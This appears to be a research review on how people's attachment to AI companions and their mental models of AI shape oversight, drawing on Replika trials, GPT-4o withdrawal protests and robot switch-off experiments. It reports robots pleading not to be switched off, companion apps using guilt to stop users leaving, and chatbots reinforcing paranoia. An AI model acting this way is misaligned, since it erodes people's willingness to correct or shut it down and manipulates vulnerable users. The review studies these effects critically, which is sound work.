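According to research cited in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), people can form bonds with chatbots while "fully aware" that there is no real person on the other side. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes interviews by Skjuve and colleagues with 18 users of the companion app Replika. Replika seemed accepting, understanding and non-judgemental, which was an important part of the relationship. Skjuve and colleagues then followed 25 users for 12 weeks and found that most relationships developed gradually, much like human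 friendships.

A user can also see the same companion chatbot in several ways. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) reports that teenagers used the same system to work through their emotions, play roles and rehearse human relationships. A teenager who practises an apology on a chatbot is treating it as a stand-in for someone else, but an hour later she may confide in it as a companion in its own right.

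Some of the clearest examples come from people who lost access to GPT-4o when OpenAI replaced it in August 2025. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) collected their posts on X. One person wrote that the chatbot was "not just LLM [large language model], code to me". Another wrote "Rest in latent space, my love". Latent space is a technical term for the numerical form in which a model represents information, so the writer knew enough about machine learning to use one of its terms in a eulogy.

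These people aren't necessarily contradicting themselves, since someone can miss something without believing it misses them. They were also writing for an audience, and Lai warns that they may have exaggerated their grief.

### Two trials of regular use

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Of these, 155 finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. The Replika group felt a greater need for company and support after one and two weeks (about 1.9 out of 5, compared with 1.5), but this difference had disappeared by the end.

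People who wanted company on the first day later saw Replika as more human-like (a correlation of 0.40), but lonelier people did not. Those who saw Replika as more human-like also reported that it had a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.52), and a more positive one. Guingrich and Graziano conclude that wanting company leads people to anthropomorphise a chatbot, and that anthropomorphising it increases the chatbot's effect on their social lives.

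The word-game results are a reason to doubt the second half of this. Some players ascribed human qualities to the games, and the more they did so, the greater the effects they reported on their relationships (a correlation of 0.33). The difference between 0.52 and 0.33 could easily be chance in groups of this size. Playing Wordle presumably had little effect on most people's family relationships, so some people may give high ratings to whatever a questionnaire asks about. Anthropomorphism made no detectable difference on a separate 18-item scale of social health.

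Four weeks after the trial, 40 of the 65 word-game players who answered a follow-up survey had kept playing, but only 14 of the 65 Replika users had kept chatting. This counts against the idea that nearly everyone who tries a companion chatbot keeps using it. But the researchers assigned people to use Replika, and many of them may never have wanted a companion, so the result is weaker evidence about people who seek one out.

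*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Participants used text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and discussed personal subjects, impersonal subjects or subjects they chose themselves. None of these conditions significantly affected loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

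People who chose to use ChatGPT for longer did worse on these measures. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show what four weeks of ChatGPT did to people overall.

Participants who trusted the chatbot more, or saw it more as a friend, also reported greater emotional dependence. This finding is the closest either trial comes to measuring judgement. But Fang and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire at the end, so they can't tell whether trust led to dependence or the reverse. They also didn't test whether more dependent participants accepted more wrong answers.

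In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed over three million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones. A trial of ordinary volunteers will include few such users, so its average results may hide effects on the people who matter most to this question.

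Smaller studies conflict about whether attachment grows. Guingrich and Graziano describe one by Chandra and colleagues, in which people who used chatbots socially for five weeks became more attached to them but not more dependent. In another, by Croes and Antheunis, 118 people talked to an older chatbot called Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. They liked it less over time and didn't come to see it as a friend.

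### What counts as attachment

Psychologists use "attachment" to mean something stricter than fondness or frequent use. An attached person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them for comfort in distress, feels secure enough because of them to explore, and suffers when separated from them. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review by Impram, Szabo and colleagues that applied this standard to 12 studies of robots and chatbots. They concluded that none of this evidence established true attachment or a distinct addiction.

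The review shows that the evidence is weak, but it doesn't show that nobody is attached. The researchers lost the records of their original search and describe their selection as incomplete. One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90% felt at least moderate social support from it. That is good evidence that they found it comforting, but not that they would suffer without it or felt bolder because of it.

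To distinguish addiction from heavy use, Impram and colleagues look for loss of control, neglect of other parts of life, or continued use despite real harm. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes research in which some people showed addictive patterns that affected their daily lives. In a survey cited in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Replika users who rated their relationship more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms, but the researchers recruited all 123 participants from social media groups about companion chatbots. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, another review, notes that addiction to social chatbots has no official diagnosis, so researchers adapt their criteria from gaming and internet use.

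Whether a user meets a psychologist's definition of attachment matters less for oversight than it does in a clinic, because simply being fond of a chatbot can lead her to excuse a wrong answer. Most of the research on judgement uses "attachment" in this looser sense.

### Forgiving errors and taking advice

Guingrich and Graziano cite an experiment by Young and Monroe in which people were less likely to blame an automated vehicle for hitting a pedestrian if they thought it had a more sophisticated mind. This hints that people may be more forgiving of machines they see as having minds, but it doesn't show whether attachment has the same effect, because the participants had no bond with the vehicle. How much people blame a system is also a poor guide to how much they rely on it. Marta could decide that her chatbot isn't to blame for adding up her receipts wrongly and still check its next total.

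Even attached users can lose trust in a chatbot. According to *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a review of research on lost or altered companions, updates and technical glitches destroyed some Replika users' trust and led them to abandon the relationship. Perhaps attached users forgive a factual mistake more easily than a change of character, because a friend who gets a date wrong is still the same friend. If so, attachment would make them more alert to a chatbot's tone than its accuracy. This is only a guess, but researchers could test it.

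*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who trust a chatbot and depend on it emotionally may struggle to tell when to be sceptical. The paper acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that anthropomorphism makes people easier to persuade. In the population quiz by Colombatto and colleagues, frequent users of companion apps even took less of the advice they thought came from ChatGPT.

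That quiz isn't a good test of attachment, though, because someone who loves her Replika may have no feelings about ChatGPT. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, a warm chatbot led people to accept more wrong answers, but it was also new to them. We still need an experiment in which people judge answers from the chatbot they are attached to.

Researchers could add one cheaply to the end of a month-long trial. Each participant would judge a mixture of right and wrong answers, half of them from the chatbot she had been using and half from a new one with the same style and accuracy. The extra overreliance on her own chatbot would be:

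P(accept | wrong, own chatbot) − P(accept | wrong, new chatbot)

If a user accepted 60% of her own chatbot's wrong answers and 45% of a new chatbot's, familiarity alone could cause some of the 15-percentage-point difference. Researchers would need to check whether the difference was larger among people who felt more attached to their chatbots.

### Reports of delusions

The most alarming claim is that a close relationship with a chatbot can cause or worsen delusions. Dohnány and colleagues cite news reports of delusional thinking, suicide and attempted homicide, and two of them have seen similar patterns among patients in UK mental health clinics. They acknowledge that these reports are anecdotal and can't establish the cause. Becoming ill may also lead someone to spend more time with a chatbot. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) likewise relies on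 "emerging clinical observations".

Dohnány and colleagues suggest that the user and the chatbot reinforce each other. A user voices a suspicion, the chatbot agrees, the user returns with a stronger version, and the chatbot adapts to that too. They simulated this in 300 short conversations about a worrying event at work, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini playing both the user and the chatbot. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. Because the model played both roles, the simulation shows how it can respond to paranoid messages, but not how a person would respond to it.

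If Dohnány and colleagues are right, users check their beliefs against the same system that reinforces them, which is a problem for oversight. The researchers add that people who replace human company with a chatbot have fewer chances to hear someone disagree.

### When the company withdraws the model

The withdrawal of GPT-4o is the best-documented case of users resisting a company's decision about a model. Wu sets out the main events:

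| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Launched GPT-4o |
| April 2025 | Reversed an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering |
| August 2025 | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in favour of GPT-5, then restored it after protests |
| September 2025 | Confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had chosen |
| February 2026 | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT after about two weeks' notice |

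Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a study in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues analyzed 54,861 Reddit posts. In the ChatGPT forum, the share of negative posts rose from 20% in the month before the switch to GPT-5 to 33% in the month after. In the Replika forum, it rose from 13% to 38% when the company removed erotic role-play in February 2023. Users of both chatbots described theirs as "gone" or as having become "someone else". De Freitas notes that people who post on Reddit aren't typical users.

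Attachment was only part of the reason for the protest. Lai read 1,482 #keep4o posts on X, written by 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed a personal bond with the model, 13% described practical dependence on it, and 6% did both. Many users also objected to having no choice. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to contain demands for rights or a say in the decision (28% compared with 15%), but not significantly more likely to contain expressions of grief. One user wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," a complaint that someone could make without being attached to the model.

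Wu analysed 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag up to March 2026. Users again wanted to keep GPT-4o both because of their relationship with it and because they doubted whether the replacement was good enough and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites research that would treat the protest as grief, "not a rational assessment of capability loss". This seems too sweeping. One user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) complains that the new version "struggles with reasoning and sometimes contradicts itself", a claim someone could check. A person who used GPT-4o for comfort may also be right that its successor comforts her less.

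Grief could still have biased users' comparisons, by making them notice the new model's errors and forget the old one's. Posts alone can't establish whether it did, but researchers could find out by showing attached users replies from both models without saying which was which.

The case complicates oversight because the protesters wanted to keep some of the qualities that worried the company. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* also mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions could lead them to oppose its withdrawal. The August protest got GPT-4o restored, so attached users can delay a company's correction of a model. They weren't necessarily wrong to object, because companies can also withdraw models for bad reasons, and users' complaints are one of the few checks on companies.

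Users also acted differently depending on what they thought their companion was. Lai describes Banks's study of the shutdown of Soulmate, another companion app. Some users thought they could carry their companion's persona to another service and tried to "reincarnate" it there. Others saw the companion as inseparable from the app and grieved as if it had died. Many #keep4o users took a similar view of GPT-4o. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", one wrote about a companion. Lai argues that moving to another company's chatbot makes no sense to someone who believes this, so protest is their only option.

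Attachment may even help users notice that a system has changed. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a doctor kept trusting an updated system about elderly patients because she didn't know the update had changed where it made errors. A user who feels that her chatbot has become "someone else" has a reason to relearn where it goes wrong. But she is reacting to a change in its manner, so her attachment wouldn't help her notice an update that changed only which drug doses the chatbot got wrong.

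## What makes people override, correct or switch off an AI?

To override, correct or switch off an AI, a person has to notice a reason to act, believe her own judgement is better than the system's, feel entitled to overrule it, and act in time. The way she thinks about the system could stop her at any of these steps.

Suppose Marta lets her chatbot reorder her tablets, and it prepares an order for twice the prescribed dose. The pharmacy will process the order in ten minutes unless she cancels it.

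| Step | Framing that could block it | What Marta might think |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a reason to act | Calculator | It copies numbers correctly, so I don't need to look |
| Trusting her own judgement | Doctor | It knows more about tablets than I do |
| Feeling entitled to act | Friend | It was only trying to help, and cancelling seems rude |
| Acting in time | Colleague | It will probably spot the problem and fix it |

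Marta has to get past all four steps, so even a modest risk of failing at each one adds up. If she has an 80% chance of getting past each step she reaches:

P(she cancels the order) = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

A warning that made her certain to notice the dose would raise this only to 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51.

A view of AI that makes people less likely to notice an error can also make them more willing to correct it. If Marta sees the chatbot as a calculator, she may not check the dose, but if she does notice a mistake, she won't worry that correcting it is rude. People can also intervene when they shouldn't, like the pilots in a simulator who shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning, so frequent overriding isn't necessarily a sign of good oversight.

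### A robot that asked to stay on

The feeling of entitlement is the hardest step to study with ordinary software, because few people feel guilty about closing it. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) tested it with Nao, a small humanoid robot. The 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes planning a week's activities with Nao and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot was chatty with some participants, claiming to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself, and businesslike with the others, only recording their answers. A researcher in another room secretly chose its responses from a script.

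A voice on a loudspeaker then told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of them, the robot responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it wouldn't get light again.

Of the 43 people who heard this plea, 13 left the robot on. Only one of the other 42 did so. Whether the robot had been chatty made no significant difference to this choice, but it did affect how long people hesitated before they tried to switch the robot off:

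| Average hesitation | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| After a chatty conversation | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| After a businesslike conversation | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

The 14 people who left the robot on could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, and six didn't want to act against its will. One said, "He asked me to leave him on, because otherwise he would be scared". Three said they had been free to choose, two were curious whether the robot would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised.

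Horstmann and colleagues had expected people to hesitate longest over the chatty robot. The researchers suggest that participants had come to see the businesslike robot as a machine, and needed time to make sense of its sudden expression of fear. If so, conflicting views of a robot can delay an intervention. But the researchers didn't ask participants what they took the robot to be then, and people also pause when they are curious about what it will do next. Hesitation times for the businesslike robot that expressed fear varied so much that a few very slow people could account for much of the difference.

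Participants in the experiment also had no reason to switch the robot off, since leaving it on did them no harm. Even so, 30 of the 43 who heard the plea switched it off. The plea seems to have made some people feel less entitled to do so, but it might not have stopped them if the robot had been about to hurt someone.

### When there is an instruction to switch it off

In *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024) told 106 students in Hungary in advance to switch off a Nao robot, which made the choice more like oversight. Each student did a short task with the robot. When they went to switch it off, it said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." A third of the students (35) left it on.

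All the participants heard the plea, so the study can't show how many would have left the robot on without it. They had worked as the robot's supervisor, as its equal or independently of it. Their role made no significant difference to how many left it on, but supervisors refused the plea faster. People who felt more tense about the request were more likely to grant it, which is a concern because real emergencies are also tense.

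People find it easier to act against a robot when someone in authority insists. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in which Bartneck and colleagues told participants to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks. Some felt compassion for the robot, but all went up to the maximum when the experimenter urged them on. In another of Bartneck's studies, participants hesitated almost three times as long before switching off a robot that had been clever and agreeable in a game. They all still switched it off, even though the researchers had told them this would erase the robot's memories and personality.

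Switching off a robot can be unpleasant even when it doesn't plead to stay on. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, asked 40 students to switch off an industrial robot arm that had been moving as if it were watching them sort screws. For 20 students, all the motors cut out at once, as they normally would, and the arm collapsed. Seventeen of them described this in negative terms such as "dying". The other 20 saw the arm slowly fold itself up before the motors stopped, and only three described it negatively.

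People also say a phone has died without thinking it was ever alive. Still, several students called the collapse sad or unsettling, and someone who dislikes switching a machine off may delay doing so next time. A gentler shutdown might not solve this, because students who saw the arm fold up also rated it as more lifelike (3.1 out of 5, compared with 2.7).

People's beliefs about what an AI is could make them more or less willing to switch it off. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, described an AI to 2,702 people as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Describing it as sentient increased people's moral concern for AI more than describing it as autonomous did, while describing it as autonomous had the larger effect on how threatening they found AI. Someone who thinks an AI can feel might therefore be slower to switch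 it off, and someone who thinks it acts on its own might be quicker, though the study didn't test this. Describing the AI as autonomous also had no effect on the policies people supported, so feeling more threatened doesn't necessarily lead people to want more control.

### Would a plea from a chatbot work?

No one seems to have published a repeat of the switch-off experiment with a language model. The robots in these studies had a line or two of scripted protest. A language model could respond to a user's reasons for switching it off, which might make its plea more persuasive or make the user suspicious.

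The closest evidence is about people who try to end a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) used a language model to play the user and say goodbye 1,200 times on popular companion apps. In 37% of cases, the app responded with an emotional tactic, such as appealing to guilt or hinting at something the user would miss. One example is "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave".

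De Freitas and colleagues then tested these tactics on 3,300 US adults. The most effective one increased how much people engaged in the chat after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment, so some people may have stayed to argue rather than to be kind. The tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app.

Leaving a chat is much less final than switching off a robot, since the user can come back. A better comparison would be asking people to delete an AI companion they had used for months. The users who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o show that some people would object to such a loss, but they were opposing a company's decision rather than making the choice themselves.

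### Giving up on a system too soon

People who feel no sympathy for a machine may override it too readily. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) gave this problem its usual name in *Algorithm Aversion*. They had people choose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had seen the model's past forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. People also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistakes.

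One possible explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect. Psychologists call this expectation the "perfect automation schema", and *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) connects it with seeing an AI as a tool. A tool should work whenever someone uses it properly, so even an occasional failure damages trust.

Few AI systems could avoid mistakes for long. A system that is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten answers (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). If a user who is right 75% of the time on her own stops using the system after its first mistake, she will make about 15 more errors in every 100 answers than if she had accepted all of the system's answers.

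A user who believes that a machine either works or is broken might accept every answer from an AI on Monday without checking, then reject every answer on Tuesday after finding its first error. Her behaviour would look inconsistent, but the same belief could explain both responses.

The students in Skitka's flight simulator, however, underestimated their computer aid's accuracy but still followed most of its wrong instructions. They had to respond quickly while doing another task, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants made a deliberate choice about a bonus. Busy people may still follow a system they have lost faith in.

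Marta forgave her chatbot for adding up her receipts wrongly. Thinking of it as a friend may have kept her from giving up on a useful system too soon, but it could also keep her using a bad one. She can't tell which she has without a record of how often the chatbot is wrong.

### A disagreement with a tool or with a teammate

Matthews and colleagues go beyond trust and propose a theory of disagreements between people and AI. They argue that a person's mental model of the AI determines what she thinks a disagreement is about, and therefore how she can resolve it.

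| | AI as an advanced tool | AI as a humanlike teammate |
|---|---|---|
| What the conflict is about | Data and methods | Relationships, roles and status |
| How the person reasons | With formal or numerical analysis | With a story about events and motives |
| What her trust depends on | Performance | Performance, and whether it seems sincere and well-meaning |
| How to settle the conflict | Examine the evidence | Talk, and consider the other side's perspective |

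To illustrate the first kind, suppose an office worker and an AI filter are each judging whether an email is a scam. They consider whether the sender's address is fake (a) and whether the spelling is bad (s), with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

threat score = (weight on address × a) + (weight on spelling × s)

The worker gives the address a weight of 0.4 and the spelling a weight of 0.5, while the filter's weights are 0.8 and 0.1. For a well-spelled email from a fake address, the worker's score is 0.4 and the filter's is 0.8. Matthews and colleagues suggest averaging the two sets of weights, which gives a score of 0.6. But if past records show that 80% of such emails are scams, the worker should adopt the filter's score.

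If the worker sees the filter as a teammate, she might instead take its warning as a criticism of her competence, or think it is taking over her job. Showing her the weights wouldn't resolve either concern. Matthews and colleagues cite an air traffic control simulation in which people were more likely to accept recommendations from an artificial agent if it was more humanlike but lower in rank. People may override an AI because it seems to be giving orders, even when it is right.

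Matthews and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants judged whether urban scenes contained a threat, alongside a robot that usually disagreed with them. Some could question the robot about its reasons, and some of these also heard it "think" aloud. This extra communication reduced trust and compromise, although the researchers had expected it to increase both. They suggest that conversation made the robot seem like an obstructive teammate, while participants who received only a short message saw it as a tool and made allowances for its mistakes.

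This explanation is hard to reconcile with the perfect automation schema. In one part of the theory, people who see an AI as a tool lose trust after occasional failures, and in another they tolerate its failures better than people who see it as a teammate. Both could be true if people expect perfection only on routine tasks, but the theory would need to include this condition in advance. A simpler explanation of the result is that participants heard the robot's reasons and found them weak.

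Matthews and colleagues call their theory preliminary. They predict that someone who switches between the two mental models will also switch between technical and personal disagreements, which researchers could test by following one person over several sessions. The theory covers "reasonable disagreements" and explicitly excludes cases where an AI schemes to avoid oversight, in which a supervisor shouldn't look for a compromise.

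### What the law asks of a supervisor

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems such as those that help decide who gets a job, mostly addresses the first and last steps. An overseer who can understand the system's limits and spot anomalies is more likely to notice a reason to act. If she can also reverse the output, or halt the system with a stop button or a similar control, she has the means to act in time.

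The second step is for the overseer to trust her own judgement. For this, Article 14 requires only that she be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since teaching Skitka's students about such errors didn't help them notice events that the automated aid failed to report. The rules don't apply until 2 December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no record yet of how well they work.

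In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. He thinks the policies can do harm by making a flawed system look safe and shifting the blame for its errors onto the person overseeing it. He would require agencies to show that the oversight works before they use a system.

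Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) share some of this worry, warning in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. But they don't think one person has to catch everything. A radiologist might correct a single report while developers look for patterns of error across thousands of reports, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to retrain the system. Green's criticism applies most strongly when an organisation relies only on someone in the radiologist's position.

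Whether people have the necessary abilities also depends on the task and the time available. Participants in Xu and colleagues' study, for example, were much better at spotting a misbehaving AI assistant than at answering hard factual questions. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this frustrating and ineffective.

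Faas and colleagues use four requirements from Sterz and colleagues for an effective overseer: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over her own conduct (she must not be exhausted, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly. A better mental model would mainly improve the overseer's knowledge, and wouldn't give her more time or a working stop button.

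### Supervising an agent that acts

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running commands and searching the web. Its user often has to supervise it while doing her own work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that current agents make this very difficult because they produce plans, commands and results faster than anyone can review them.

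Many agents ask for permission before certain actions. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests in a week and one of them would delete the wrong folder. A user who approves everything will be right 199 times, so she learns from nearly every request that she doesn't need to read them. Mitchell and colleagues call the resulting loss of attention "approval fatigue". It can affect even a user who knows that the agent makes mistakes.

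Mitchell and colleagues also cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues on experienced software developers who supervise coding agents. These developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed its code was correct if it passed unit tests (automatic checks of small parts of a program). Reading a plan is much quicker than reading hundreds of lines of code, but an agent can depart from its plan, and tests can't catch a fault nobody thought to test for.

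A developer could end up checking an AI agent's plan instead of its actions whether she sees the agent as a colleague or a machine. She may treat a colleague's plan as a promise, or a machine's plan as instructions it will follow exactly. Switching between the two views therefore wouldn't protect her from this mistake.

The problem may get worse the longer people use an AI. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", in which operators get less practice as a system does more, so they are least prepared to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think this also applies to agents. A developer who hasn't written much code for a year may find it harder to spot mistakes in an agent's code, and so be less sure that her own judgement is better.

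Experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. In the usage data reported in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

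This could be a better use of experienced users' attention, since they no longer have to read hundreds of harmless requests. But they may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more interruptions however closely they watched. The figures don't show how many serious errors they missed, and an interruption can come too late if the agent has already deleted a file.

### Treating a model as an insider

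Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has proposed an alternative to seeing AI as a tool or a friend. He argues that a company should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it in the middle of a task (*Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, The Next Web, October 2026).

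This framing could help with the two middle steps. A bank can require a second signature on a large payment without accusing the employee who requested it of wrongdoing, and its staff know they are allowed to ask questions. A supervisor who saw an agent this way could stop it without thinking it was stupid or malicious, and could respect its abilities without assuming it was right.

However, an insider is still a kind of colleague, and people can be reluctant to challenge colleagues. If Matthews and colleagues are right, comparing an AI agent to an insider could turn a technical disagreement into a personal one. The comparison may also lead supervisors to expect the warning signs of a troubled employee, such as nervousness or a grudge, and miss an agent that does the wrong thing without showing any.

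None of the studies described here tested whether calling an AI an insider makes people more willing to stop it. The proposal may matter more for the controls a company builds than for what its staff believe. For example, a rule requiring a second signature on an agent's large payments works even if the supervisor thinks of the agent as a friend, as long as the second signer reads the request before signing.

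## Can users' beliefs about AI be corrected, and does that improve oversight?

Many remedies try to correct what users believe about AI by explaining how a system works or reminding them that it isn't human. These sometimes change what people believe, but there is little evidence that they help people catch errors, partly because few researchers have counted the errors. Other remedies, such as requiring a second signature on large payments, don't require changing what staff believe about AI.

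A remedy could change what a user believes about a system, how much she says she trusts it, how much she relies on it, or how many of its errors she catches. Researchers can easily measure beliefs and stated trust with a questionnaire, but oversight depends more on reliance and errors caught, which they have to observe.

### Explaining how the system works

The idea that users need AI explained to them predates today's chatbots. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) taught people how a music recommender chose songs, so that they could adjust it to their taste. People learned this quickly, and those whose mental models improved most were more likely to be satisfied with the recommender after adjusting it.

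In a 2013 study, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza and colleagues varied how much of a software system an explanation covered and how faithfully it described that system. Covering more of the system improved users' mental models more than describing it more faithfully did. But users found badly oversimplified explanations more demanding and lost trust in them.

These studies measured beliefs and satisfaction. A music recommender is also easy to supervise, because a listener knows within seconds that she dislikes a song. But Marta could understand exactly how her chatbot produces text and still not know that its summary of her discharge letter left out a warning.

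Explaining language models to people has had small effects on how wary they were of self-contradictory answers and how concerned they were about privacy. The clearest effect on errors comes from Skitka's flight simulator study, where a lesson beforehand on how people go wrong with automated aids reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed but not the number of events they missed. Knowing how people go wrong with an aid may be more useful to a supervisor than knowing how the aid works.

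People who know more about AI seem to handle its errors better. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. But the study included no teaching, and participants rated their own familiarity with seven AI topics after answering the questions, so the result can't show what a course would do. People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable also tended to use chatbots more often (a correlation of 0.41), and frequent users tended to trust chatbots more (0.33). A course that encouraged people to use chatbots more might raise their trust along with their knowledge.

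Teaching can also make people too suspicious. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) found that people were slightly inclined to judge online news false rather than true. They warn that badly designed lessons about generative AI could make genuine news even less believable. The same could happen with a chatbot's answers. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a course makes users 10 percentage points less likely to accept any answer:

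| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Sound decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 72 (90%) | 10 (50%) | 82 |
| After the course | 64 (80%) | 12 (60%) | 76 |

The course helps users catch two more errors, but it also leads them to reject eight more right answers. That could be worthwhile for drug doses, where accepting one wrong answer may do far more harm than rejecting four right ones. For most everyday questions, it would do more harm than good. The course would still appear successful in a trial that counted only the errors people caught.

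Explaining a single answer is different from explaining the system, and it can make oversight worse. Yazan and colleagues cite a study by Si and colleagues in which ChatGPT's explanations made people less accurate when the explanations were wrong. Many chatbots can also show their reasoning before they answer. According to research reviewed in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026), people's trust depends mainly on whether they agree with the answer, and much less on the quality of the reasoning.

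### Reminders that a chatbot isn't human

Several US states now require companies to remind users that they are talking to an AI. New York's rule applies to AI companions and covers users of all ages. New York State Senate's *Section 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires a company to tell each user that she "is not communicating with a human". This notice is required at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours if the conversation continues.

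The California Legislature's narrower *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to tell adults that they are talking to AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to AI, then remind them and suggest a break at least every three hours. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service.

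Other states have adopted their own versions. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gave these intervals in June:

| Required reminders | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for all users | Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for minors only | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
| Every three hours for adults and every hour for minors | Connecticut, Washington |

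If Marta lived in New York and talked to a companion chatbot for half an hour every night, she would see the notice once a day but never talk long enough to get the three-hour reminder. In California she might not see a notice, because she already knows the chatbot is a program.

In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), New York legislator Alex Bores argued for reminding users that they are talking to an AI. He accepted that users already know this, but said that "you start to treat it like it is a human". In his view, a reminder interrupts the process of becoming attached.

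Public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo disputed this in a February 2026 opinion paper. They argue that reminders are unlikely to work because several studies have found that people attached to a chatbot already know it isn't human. "The evidence does not currently support this idea", Laestadius says in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

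The two researchers also describe how reminders could do harm. Reminding users that no human is there to judge them could encourage them to reveal more, and people tend to feel closer to those they confide in. A reminder could also upset someone who is lonely. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo describes a "bittersweet paradox" in which people feel supported by a chatbot and sad that it is artificial. The researchers are most concerned that a reminder could increase the risk of suicide in a vulnerable user who wants to join the chatbot in its "reality".

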